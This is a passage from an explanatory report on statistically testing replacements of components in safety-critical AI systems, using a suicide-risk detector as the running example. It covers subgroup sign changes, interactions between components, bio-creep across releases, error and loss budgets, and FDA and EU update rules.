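3. Take the smaller of the two sums, called Q.
4. Conclude that there is a sign change if Q exceeds a critical value, which rises with the number of segments.

The square is about 63 for English speakers and about 60 for Spanish speakers, so Q is 60. This is far above 2.71, the critical value for two segments at a 5% error rate, so there is very strong evidence of a sign change. Because Q is the smaller sum, a very clear gain can't make up for weak evidence of a loss.

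The Gail-Simon test often misses real sign changes. Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, a short program that runs the test, includes sample data for four subgroups with effects of +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 points. The gain is 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the largest loss is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The test statistic, Q, is 4.3, below the critical value of 5.4 for four subgroups, and the p-value is 0.09. An ordinary test of whether the four effects differ gives a p-value of about 0.01. So the data show that the effects differ, but not that they go in opposite directions.

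More segments make a loss harder to confirm. With ten segments the critical value is 11, so a loss confined to one segment has to be at least 3.3 standard errors from zero for the test to detect it. For a segment like the Spanish one, with 500 messages and 21% churn, 3.3 standard errors is nearly 7 points. A company that approved every candidate unless this test found a sign change would be using a version of the no-detected-harm rule, which passes bad updates when data are scarce.

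The test is more useful after a candidate has failed in one segment and the company is considering a different detector for each language. The company can also include its 2-point margin in the test by adding it to every change before squaring. The test then shows whether the candidate is acceptable in some segments and unacceptable in others.

### When the interaction is not significant

Suppose the company had only 100 Spanish messages, and the candidate caught 8 that the old component missed but missed 13 that the old component caught. The change for Spanish speakers would be −5 points, with a lower confidence bound of −12.5, so the candidate would fail any reasonable margin. The difference between this change and the change for English speakers would be −7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −16.2 to +1.7. Because that interval includes zero, the company could still report that it found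 no significant difference between language groups. Clinical trials are rarely large enough to detect interactions, and Tanniou and colleagues note that a non-significant result can give a "false sense of consistency".

An interaction takes more data to estimate than an average effect because its standard error is larger. If a test set has two equal segments, each segment has half the cases, so the standard error of its change is √2 times that of the overall change. Subtracting one segment's change from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice that of the overall change. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall change therefore takes four times as many cases.

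The interaction may also be smaller than the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers an interaction half the size of the average effect, as when a treatment raises a score by 25 in one group and 15 in the other. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power multiplies the required sample size by another four, which gives the 16 in the title. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. Estimates of the interaction that did reach significance would on average be more than three times too large.

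The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If the treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more data than detecting the average. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists sample sizes that follow the same pattern: 664 people for an interaction twice as large as the main effect, 2,656 for one of equal size and 10,624 for one half as large.

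These figures assume equal groups, and a small segment requires even more data. In the suicide-risk example, the standard error of the contrast is nearly seven times that of the overall change (1.96 points against 0.29), so estimating the contrast as precisely as the overall change would take about 46 times as many messages. The company could detect the interaction with 10,000 messages only because it was very large, at 17.3 points.

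Experts can disagree about who benefits from a treatment even when the interaction is statistically significant. Tanniou and colleagues describe a trial that compared the blood thinner clopidogrel with aspirin. Overall, clopidogrel reduced the risk of heart attack, stroke or vascular death by 8.7%. Among the trial's three patient groups, the risk fell by 23.8% in those with diseased leg arteries but rose by 3.7% in another group. The p-value for the difference between groups was 0.042. The English authority concluded that the drug benefited the whole population, while the German authority accepted a benefit only for the patients with diseased leg arteries.

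A company replacing a detector can mostly avoid this dispute by basing approval on a separate non-inferiority test in each segment. The size of an interaction doesn't measure harm. A candidate that gains 6 points for English speakers and 1 point for Spanish speakers has an interaction of 5 points but harms neither group, and one that loses 3 points in both groups has no interaction. Estimating the interaction is mainly useful for finding out why a segment failed.

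### Two changes that only work together

The rest of the system can also change the sign of an effect. In the invented figures below, the company considers a new detector and a new alert threshold. System recall is the share of at-risk messages that a human helper answers in time. It is lower than the catch rate if some alerts wait too long in the queue.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
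| Old detector | 90% | 85% |
| New detector | 84% | 91% |

The new detector lowers recall by 6 points at the old threshold and raises it by 6 at the new one, so the interaction is 6 − (−6), or 12 points. This is possibly because the new detector gives most messages lower scores, so many at-risk messages no longer set off an alert at the old threshold. The new, lower threshold restores those alerts, but with the old detector it produces so many false alarms that the helpers fall behind.

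A team that tests one change at a time would reject both and never find the best combination. Adding the separate effects (−6 and −5) would predict a recall of 79% instead of 91%. Averaging would also mislead, because the new detector's effect averages zero across the two thresholds.

Once both changes are live, they also have to be reversed together. If an engineer restores only the old threshold, recall falls to 84%. Restoring only the old detector lowers it to 85%. A rollout that updates the detector on Monday and the threshold on Thursday leaves users with 84% recall, the lowest of the four combinations, for three days.

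Medical researchers study pairs of treatments like this in factorial trials, which assign people to both treatments, either one or neither. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, explain that researchers often use such a trial to test two treatments without needing many more people than a trial of one. The usual analysis then compares everyone who received a treatment with everyone who didn't, which assumes that the treatments don't interact. Applied to the table, that analysis would make the detector look useless. Kahan and colleagues say that a trial planned this way is too small to measure the interaction well. A trial that aims to measure the interaction should report its size, with a confidence interval, as the main result.

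The company could test all four combinations on the same stored messages, but that would show only which messages set off an alert. Measuring whether a helper answers in time requires a realistic simulation of the queue or a live trial. With 2,500 at-risk messages for each combination, the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about 9 to 15 points. In a live trial, each combination would need its own team of helpers, because false alarms from one would delay responses to the others.

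### Replacing modules in a simulated robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, measured how changing one learned part affects a whole system. Their simulated two-armed robot had to put a peg in a hole, controlled in turn by four modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. They trained four versions of each module, changing only the random seed. They replaced one module at a time, which gave 48 possible updates, and ran each resulting system from the same 100 starting positions.

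Replacing the reaching module changed the success rate by between −59 and +55 percentage points, but the average change was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.90). One reaching module completed the task 88% of the time when it controlled the robot alone, compared with 3% to 27% for the other three. Swapping it in raised success by 46 to 55 points, and swapping it out lowered success by 31 to 59 points.

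The average is zero partly because the design includes every exchange in both directions, A for B and B for A. The gains and losses would therefore largely cancel whatever the modules were like. The result still shows that we can infer little about any one update from an average over many.

A second task, opening a door, gives clearer evidence of an interaction. Replacing one weak grasping module with the best one raised success from 0% to 83% in one system, from 37% to 43% in another and from 97% to 100% in a third. It made no difference in the fourth, which already succeeded every time. The best placing module didn't help the system that always failed, which never got far enough to use it. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the jump from 0% to 83% is too large to be chance.

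Qin and colleagues also asked whether testing a module alone is enough to decide on an update. They compared three rules, each of which tolerated a loss of up to 5 points:

- **Module test:** compare how often the old and new modules succeed when each controls the robot alone.
- **Full test:** compare the whole system before and after the update.
- **Combined rule:** rely on the module test if the two modules differ by at least 10 points, and otherwise run the full test.

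A decision counted as correct if it accepted an update that raised the system's success rate or rejected one that did not. The module test and the full test each gave 36 correct decisions out of 48. The combined rule gave 39 and required the full test for only half of the updates.

This makes the module test look as good as the full test, but the two tests made different mistakes. Of the full test's 12 mistakes, 11 were losses within the 5-point tolerance and one was an exact tie, both of which the rule is designed to accept. The published counts imply that the module test also accepted three updates that lowered the system's performance by 5 points or more. The combined rule caught all three. For a safety component, those three updates are the strongest argument for testing the whole system.

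The combined rule would save less work for a suicide-risk detector. The robot modules varied greatly in quality because most of them were bad at the task. Successive versions of a working detector usually differ by much less than 10 points, so almost every update would still need the full test. Qin and colleagues also tried a simpler check, which measured how much each module's movements differed from those of the other versions. It ranked the best module for reaching third out of four, so a large difference in behaviour didn't identify a good module.

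### Better parts, worse systems

Improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement. They studied a system for driverless cars in which one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and two others use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but both detection models got worse, even after the researchers retrained them to work with it. On a 100-point scale of detection quality, one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and one pedestrian detector from 34.4 to 27.6.

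The car score fell because the new distance model was better at short range but worse at long range, and most cars are far away. The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but the pedestrian detector had also trained on distant people. Their shapes were now noisier, which probably made the detector worse at recognising nearby people. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby people, switching to the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The drop for cars is small and has no confidence interval, so the pedestrian result is more convincing.

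Wu and colleagues also describe errors that cancel out. For example, suppose a translation step exaggerates distress and the detector that reads the translation underestimates it. Correcting only the translation would then make the detector miss more messages. Retraining the detector may not help if the old errors carried information it needed.

Systems built from language models have similar problems. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared pipelines, in which one model call passes its result to the next, with a single call that is given the whole problem. The pipelines lost up to 40.5 points of accuracy on mathematics questions, mostly because later stages no longer had the original problem. For one model, rewriting the instruction for a single stage increased the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points. Such a rewrite needs the same testing as a new component, even though an operator might regard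 it as a minor edit.

Adding a useful component can also make a system worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components for an AI agent built on a small language model. The agent's average score over ten random seeds was 0.233 out of 1 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components.

Some teams estimate how much a component matters by switching it off. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) explains why this exaggerates the component's importance. In a layered defence, each stage handles what earlier stages pass on, so removing one changes the inputs to all later stages. Replacing it changes those inputs differently, so only a test with the actual replacement shows the replacement's effect.

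The effect may also depend on how busy the system is. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that a system close to its resource limits may shorten the text it gives a model or switch off the step that verifies answers. A candidate that needs more computing power could therefore pass every test on an idle server but run without verification at peak load. Monitoring each model separately may not reveal this. A company that had run such systems for a year reports in *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) that the speed and error rates of individual models did not reveal problems in the system as a whole.

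### People who have learned the old mistakes

Human users adapt to a component's weaknesses. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now concern elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting those predictions.

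They tested the idea in a game with paid online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an AI judged whether an object was defective. Workers could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always misjudging blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Teams earned more if the update only removed errors, but if it introduced new kinds of errors, they did worse than teams whose AI had stayed at 80%.

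The workers eventually learned the new pattern, so the harm may be temporary. But the game gave them immediate feedback on every answer. The staff of a suicide-risk service may never find out about a missed message, so they could take much longer to notice that the detector has changed.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. The suicide-risk candidate still catches 8,650 of the 9,000 messages that the incumbent caught, a score of 96%. For Spanish speakers, it still catches 310 of 400, or 78%. If moderators have learned to check slang by hand because the incumbent misses it, but rely on the detector for Spanish, nobody will be checking the Spanish messages that the replacement newly misses.

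Developers can train a model to avoid new errors by penalizing each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In experiments on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, Bansal and colleagues could often improve compatibility with the old version while losing little accuracy, although high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The company can also tell its staff which kinds of messages the new detector handles worse.

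### What to test alone and what to test together

The company can test the detector alone for anything that depends only on the message and the detector's answer. This includes the catch rate and false-alarm rate in each segment, and whether the detector meets the floor and the non-inferiority margin. The test has to use the threshold the detector will have in service and messages in the form that earlier steps will deliver. A candidate that fails this test doesn't need a more expensive test of the whole system.

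Approving the detector also requires testing the assembled system, because the harm depends partly on what happens after an alert. These tests have to measure how many at-risk messages a helper answers in time and how long the queue gets, and check whether other safeguards catch the new misses and whether the system still works at peak load. They should include the staff who will use the detector and last long enough for them to encounter its new mistakes. System recall also needs its own margin and floor, since a margin on the detector's catch rate doesn't limit delays.

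Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical, because six components with two versions each make 64 systems. The company can limit the full tests to the system now in service, the one it plans to release, and every mixture that could occur during a gradual rollout or a partial rollback. If it can't test a particular mixture, it should make the parts switch together so that the mixture never reaches users.

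## Can a series of acceptable replacements end in an unacceptable system?

After a release, the candidate becomes the incumbent for the next comparison, so the next test doesn't measure any protection already lost. Suppose the company replaces its suicide-risk detector ten times, and each version catches a share of at-risk messages 1 percentage point lower than the one before. Every loss is within a 2-point margin, but the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. Out of 100,000 at-risk messages a year, the detector now misses 20,000 instead of 10,000.

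A series of replacements can end in an unacceptable system even if every verdict is correct. With 10,000 test messages and 8.4% churn, a candidate that is 1 point worse than the version it replaces passes a 2-point margin about 96% of the time. That verdict is correct, because the loss is smaller than the margin. Ten such replacements in a row all pass about 70% of the time, and larger tests would make this more likely.

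A floor limits the decline, but only once the detector's performance has fallen almost to that level. With an 80% floor, the first nine versions would probably pass and the tenth fail.

Small segments can decline faster if they have wider margins. With a 5-point margin, five replacements that each lose 3 points would lower the catch rate for Spanish speakers from 80% to 65%. The company would refuse a single candidate that caused the same 15-point loss.

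A decline this steady usually has a cause, such as a company that keeps switching to cheaper models, but chance alone can produce a smaller decline. If each version is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse than the last, the detector will be at least 4 points worse after ten replacements about 17% of the time.

### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the latest drug that passed such a trial. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the risk is greater for software because updates are quick and easy. Makers may also have financial reasons to release changes that help nobody, for example because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that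 keeps changing.

They simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model. An update counted as acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lost no more than 5 points on the other. They compared six approval policies:

- **Approve everything.** This policy controls no error.
- **Latest version:** test each candidate against the last approved version, with a 5% error rate for each test.
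- **First version:** test each candidate against the original, also at 5%.
- **Error count:** test each candidate against every version approved so far. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier one, so gradual decline counts as an error.
- **Error ratio:** make the same comparisons, but limit bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. Each proven improvement earns the maker a larger allowance for error.
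- **No updates:** keep the original.

The table shows sensitivity in three of the scenarios, each of which they simulated 50 times. Specificity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Candidates get steadily worse (final) | Candidates alternately improve and decline (final) | Each candidate is 4 points better (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
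| Latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Error count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Error ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

In the first scenario, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Two consecutive updates therefore left the model 1.25 points worse on both measures, although each update had improved one of them. The latest-version policy approved about nine updates, and the model lost about 7 points on both measures, which is more than the 5-point margin. A suicide-risk detector could decline in the same way if one release missed more true cases to reduce false alarms, and the next accepted more false alarms to detect only some of those cases again.

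Comparing candidates only with the first version prevented this decline but did badly in the second scenario. The first version was poor there, so later versions could get much worse and still pass. The two stricter policies did well in both scenarios because a candidate had to pass a comparison with every earlier version.

### What the stricter policies cost

The stricter policies refuse or delay good updates. In the third scenario, where every candidate was an improvement, the error-count policy approved about 3 updates, compared with 18 under the policy that approved everything. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80%, so the cost was the time that users spent with a worse version. (The text of the paper mentions a 4-point gap between the final models of two policies, but its table shows both at 80.2%.)

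The delay did more harm in another scenario, where the maker retrained the model on a growing set of patient data. Average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% under the error-count policy and 92.2% when the maker could release everything, although the final models reached 95.2% and 95.8%. In the suicide-risk service, a gap of 9.7 points would mean 9,700 extra misses a year. The simulation exaggerates the usual harm, because the original model had trained on very little data and caught only 57% of cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that the stricter policies prevent bio-creep without a substantial loss of good updates. Even allowing for this exaggeration, their conclusion describes the final models better than the period before their release.

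The protection also depends on stable conditions. In another simulation, every candidate was worse on average than the version in use, but the two versions' performance rose and fell at different times, so the candidate sometimes looked better. The error-count policy approved some of these candidates, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the maker had never updated.

An automatic approval policy also cannot run indefinitely without serious drawbacks. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 time steps still allows about one every 75 steps. If the limit covered the product's whole life instead, the policy would eventually use up its allowance for error and approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

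### A fixed reference and a loss budget

The simplest safeguard is to keep an approved version as a fixed reference and test every candidate against it, as Afdideh and colleagues do in their sepsis simulation. With a 2-point margin below the original, the first of the ten declining detectors would still pass. The second, exactly 2 points below the original, would have only a 5% chance of passing, so the catch rate would probably stay at 89%.

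The reference should move up when a new version proves better and never move down. Otherwise, a company whose detector had improved from 90% to 94% could let it fall to 88%. Each segment also needs its own reference. If the company used the candidate for English messages and kept the incumbent for Spanish, each would be the reference for its own language.

The company has to be able to run the reference version on new messages, which may be impossible if a supplier has retired it. Churn is also likely to grow as versions drift further from the reference. If churn rises from 8.4% to 15%, the number of messages needed for 80% power at a 2-point margin rises from about 1,300 to about 2,300 under the planning formula.

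A cumulative loss budget limits the total performance the component may lose across all replacements. The company can set this limit as it sets a margin, by estimating harm. It then has to decide how to check that it has stayed within the budget.

Dividing a 2-point budget among ten releases would give each a margin of 0.2 points. Each test would then need about 130,000 at-risk messages, more than the service receives in a year. Adding up the measured changes from ten separate tests isn't much better, because their sampling errors accumulate. With 10,000 new messages in each test, the standard error of the total is about 0.9 points, so the lower confidence bound is 1.5 points, or three-quarters of the budget, below the measured total.

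Comparing the newest candidate directly with the reference avoids both problems. With 10,000 messages and 15% churn, the standard error is about 0.4 points, no matter how many releases came in between. The company should therefore add up separate results only if it can no longer run the reference.

### An error budget across releases

Even with a good reference, the chance of at least one false approval grows with each release. At a 5% error rate, it reaches 40% after ten unacceptable candidates, the same as for ten unacceptable segments.

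Balachandran deals with this by fixing one error budget for the whole series of updates. The kth test gets a share proportional to 1/k², so the shares add up to a finite total even if the series never ends. With a total budget of 5%, the first test has an error rate of 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%.

The stricter error rates require more data, but the amount grows slowly. At 8.4% churn and a 2-point margin, the planning formula gives about 1,550 messages for the first test, 3,800 for the tenth and 6,000 for the hundredth. A company that expects exactly ten releases could instead use an error rate of 0.5% for every test, which takes about 2,450 messages per test.

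This schedule rules out bio-creep only when wrong verdicts cause it, although Balachandran states the claim without that limit. The guarantee covers each update at its stated tolerance, relative to the version it replaces. If ten successive updates each lower the catch rate by 1 point, within a 2-point tolerance, all ten approvals are correct and the catch rate still falls to 80%. A company that updates its detector regularly therefore needs a loss budget, which limits the sum of the true losses, as well as an error budget, which limits false approvals.

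The loss budget and the error budget are easy to combine if every test uses the same fixed reference. A false approval then means approving a detector that has exceeded its total loss budget, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. If the reference is raised after an improvement, the test that showed the improvement also needs a share of the error budget. Otherwise, a lucky result could set a standard that no version has reached.

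### Why test data wear out

A fixed set of test messages becomes less informative each time developers use it. Suppose that before each release, they add 100 of the test messages that the incumbent missed to the training data. The next version learns those 100 messages, which raises its measured catch rate by 1 point but doesn't help it catch any others. If the detector also loses 1 point in real use with each release, the measured rate stays the same. After ten releases, the measured rate is still about 90%, although the true rate is 80%.

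A fixed reference doesn't solve this problem. Only the new version has learned the test messages, so the comparison would show no loss.

Test results can influence development even if nobody trains on the test messages. If developers try 20 equally good variants on the same 10,000 messages and keep the highest scorer, luck alone will give it a measured advantage of about half a point, assuming the variants' results are independent. Retesting it on the same messages would reproduce the lucky score.

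The remedy is to use new data for each decision. Feng and colleagues' error guarantees rely on testing each model only on data collected after the maker proposed it. Zhang and colleagues allow an exception after a failed test only if the team declared a valid plan for testing in stages in advance. Balachandran also uses new traffic for each update, but suggests that the overall error guarantee would still hold if tests shared traffic. This is true only if the earlier results played no part in producing or choosing the later candidates, which is unlikely when the same developers work on every version.

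Some methods let machine-learning competitions reuse one test set for many submissions. According to Feng and colleagues, these methods can't evaluate an update that uses a kind of information not collected before. For example, if a new suicide-risk detector also considered the time of day, it couldn't be tested on old messages stored without a time.

The need for new data limits how often a company can safely update. Collecting enough Spanish messages for one test with a 2-point margin takes almost eight months, so the company could run only about three such tests in two years. To release a new version every month, it would need either a wider margin, which allows faster decline, or another source of Spanish messages.

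Old test messages are still useful for development. The company can also keep them as a check for known failures, as long as it doesn't treat a good score on them as evidence of performance on new messages.

### FDA's change control plans

US medical device makers generally need FDA authorisation before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI devices can get a series of planned updates authorised in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the updates, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

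FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for acceptance criteria that the maker defines before making the changes. The maker proposes the criteria and FDA reviews them, so different devices can have different margins. FDA considers an update that fails its criteria a deviation from the plan, and releasing it anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell. This edition dates from December 2024 and was replaced by a new one in August 2025.

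StarFish Medical, a device-design company, gives the example of a plan that lets a manufacturer retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms if sensitivity stays within preset non-inferiority margins. Whether such a plan prevents bio-creep depends on which version each update is compared with. A limit of 2 points below the previous release could let sensitivity fall by almost 20 points over ten updates, whereas a limit of 2 points below the version the FDA reviewed allows a total loss of no more than 2 points.

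The agency's staff described a fixed standard in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 edition. They said makers should assess the combined effect of all planned changes, as well as each change separately, to help show that the modified device will remain as safe and effective as it would be without any of them. Under that standard, a maker couldn't defend a large cumulative loss of safety or effectiveness by pointing out that each step was small.

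Under the 2024 edition, test data should typically represent the people who will use the device, for example in race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. The data should also be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. An average can hide a small group's losses even when the data are representative, so a plan also needs acceptance criteria for each important group.

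A separate rule applies when a maker seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, FDA requires the maker to compare the new device with the version it authorised before any changes under that plan. This prevents the maker from using a version that has declined through a series of updates FDA hadn't reviewed. A modified version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later application. Successive predicates can still get worse, but each new one requires another review.

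*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published in August 2026 by IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, recommends criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". Makers should also have a mechanism to stop a change that fails its criteria. Revising the plan will usually require a new authorisation, which makes it harder to widen a margin after a bad result. The document is meant to bring national approaches closer together and doesn't create legal requirements.

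IMDRF also says that updated software should continue to meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised version. These requirements are a floor, so the plan still needs a limit on total loss relative to the authorised version's measured performance.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can follow a voluntary code to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of that code, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk in question or publish a summary of the model's safety report, but it must justify the comparison in the report it gives to the EU's AI Office.

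A model has to meet three conditions to qualify for a particular risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

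A benchmark of dangerous capabilities measures potential harm rather than protection, so the inequality is the reverse of the one for a detector. The upper confidence bound of the change in score has to be below +m, where m is the increase that counts as negligible, whereas a detector's lower bound has to be above −m. The chapter gives no number for m. It also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

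"Margin of error" could be read to mean that any increase small enough to be chance is acceptable, which would be the no-detected-harm rule again. In an invented example, the reference model answers 40 of 100 questions about a dangerous skill correctly, the new model answers 43, and churn is 10%. The 3-point increase could easily be chance, but its upper confidence bound is about 8 points. Under this reading, a model would qualify more easily if it were tested on only a few questions, and the chapter specifically allows light-weight benchmarks.

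The chapter guards against this reading by requiring developers to account for measurement errors and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The two margins work in opposite directions, since the margin of error permits a slightly higher score and the safety margin requires room for uncertainty. The most sensible way to combine them is to require the upper confidence bound to fall within the negligible increase. The model in the example would then fail unless an 8-point increase was negligible. But the chapter doesn't give a formula or an error rate, so two developers could reach different verdicts from the same scores.

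### Can an exempted model be the next reference?

Bio-creep would be possible here if a model that had used the exemption could become the reference for the next one. If ten successive models each scored 1 percentage point higher than the one before, the score on the dangerous skill would rise from 40% to 50%, even if each increase was negligible.

A model can qualify as a safe reference if it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or if it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report. In both cases, the developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. None of these conditions explicitly excludes a model that used the exemption itself.

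The requirement that a reference model complete the full assessment may indirectly exclude exempted models. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the full assessment that the exempted model skipped. This implies that an exempted model hasn't completed the full assessment, so it couldn't serve as a reference.

But a developer could argue that an exempted model has completed everything the assessment required of it, because the duty to arrange external evaluations applies "unless" the model is similarly safe or safer. The first reading fits the wording about skipped parts better and prevents a chain of exemptions, but the second is plausible enough that a developer might rely on it.

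Even under the second reading, two requirements limit how far a chain could go. Every model's risks must still be acceptable under the developer's criteria, which act as a safety floor by capping risk. The developer also can't use a model as a reference if it has good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. But developers write those criteria themselves, and a chain of exempted models would produce less outside evidence that something had gone wrong. The European Commission could remove the doubt by stating that a model which relied on the exemption for a given risk can't be the safe reference for that risk.

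## How do the results become a decision to replace, limit or keep?

The tests produce a separate result for each floor, segment and measure, and a company should decide how to combine these results before it sees any of them. The company can replace the incumbent everywhere, limit the candidate to the segments where it passed, or keep the incumbent.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Each test compares a confidence interval with a limit. The candidate passes if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if it is all on the wrong side. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* gives the example of an app update that is allowed to slow page loading by at most 50 milliseconds. An interval of 5 to 35 milliseconds passes, while one of 5 to 65 is inconclusive.

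Neither a failure nor an inconclusive result allows release. Testing more cases may turn an inconclusive result into a pass, but it would almost certainly confirm a failure. After a failure, developers therefore have to change the candidate and test the new version on new data.

### The order of the steps

1. **Freeze the plan.** The company stores an exact copy of the incumbent. It then fixes the candidate, segments, margins, floors, error rate and rollback triggers. The plan passes if every segment has enough test cases. If one has too few, the company collects more before testing.
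2. **Check the floors.** Both versions have to clear the floor in every segment and stay within the limit on false alarms.
3. **Test each segment** against its margin.
4. **Test the average** against a tighter margin.
5. **Test the assembled system**, including the staff who respond to alerts.
6. **Release in stages.** At each stage, a pass means expanding, a failure means rolling back, and an inconclusive result means holding the candidate's share of traffic where it is.

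The order of the steps doesn't change the error rate, because a candidate has to pass all of them. Floors come first because no gain elsewhere can make up for missing one, and because the incumbent's result shows whether keeping it is a safe fallback. Abbas and colleagues use the same order for systems built on language models, starting with limits on severe harm, which should hold for each affected group. Only systems within those limits are then compared on net benefit.

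Testing segments before the average also helps because a team that already knows the average improved will look for reasons to excuse a bad result in one segment. The average still needs its own test to catch small losses spread across every segment. Tests with staff come late because they are expensive, and live traffic comes last because mistakes there harm people.

### Applying the procedure to the detector

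Suppose the company sets a floor of 75% and a margin of 5 points in each segment, and a margin of 1 point for the average. The 5-point margin is hard to defend on grounds of harm, but 500 Spanish messages are too few to test a much tighter one.

| Test | Candidate for everyone | Candidate for English, incumbent for Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, English-speaking adults | pass (93.5%) | pass (93.5%) |
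| Floor, English-speaking teenagers | pass (89.0%) | pass (89.0%) |
| Floor, Spanish speakers | fail (65.0%) | pass (80.0%) |
| Margin, English-speaking adults | pass (+2.5 points) | pass (+2.5 points) |
| Margin, English-speaking teenagers | pass (+1.0) | pass (+1.0) |
| Margin, Spanish speakers | fail (−15.0) | pass (no change) |
| Margin, average | pass (+1.4) | pass (+2.15) |

Full replacement clearly fails both the safety floor and the non-inferiority margin for Spanish speakers. Even at the favourable ends of the intervals, the candidate's catch rate for them is about 68.5% and its loss is about 12 points, so collecting more Spanish messages would not make it pass.

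### Splitting the traffic

Using the candidate for English and the incumbent for Spanish would catch 9,215 of the 10,000 messages, more than either detector would catch alone. This would improve detection for English speakers without reducing it for Spanish speakers.

This works only if the service identifies languages reliably. If it sent a tenth of the Spanish messages to the candidate by mistake, the catch rate for Spanish speakers would fall from 80% to 78.5%, assuming those messages were typical. They may not be typical, because messages that are short or mix two languages are the hardest to sort, and the candidate may handle these especially badly.

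Abbas and colleagues argue that a router, the software that assigns each request to a model, is part of a system's safety policy. A router with good average accuracy can still send the most dangerous cases to the weaker model. They recommend using a specialised model only within a defined area, watching for changes in the requests, and keeping a way to pass doubtful cases to a broader model or a person.

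The company could send messages in an uncertain language to both detectors and alert a helper if either flags them. Doing this for all 10,000 messages would catch 9,490, because the detectors share only 510 misses. But it would raise more false alarms than either detector alone, so the helpers might not be able to keep up.

The plan should include the split from the start. If the company adds it only after seeing the Spanish failure, the split counts as a repaired candidate and needs new test data under the procedure of Zhang and colleagues. If the plan includes both the split and full replacement, the company can avoid a stricter error rate by testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. It should test the split first, because a failure in either English segment would also rule out full replacement.

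A split leaves Spanish speakers with an ageing detector that still misses one in five of their messages. Once English speakers have the new version, the company has less reason to hurry, so when it approves the split, it should also set a deadline for a better Spanish detector.

### Releasing in stages

In the first stage, the candidate runs on all traffic, but the incumbent's output still determines which messages reach a helper. Staff can then read the messages for which the two outputs differ.

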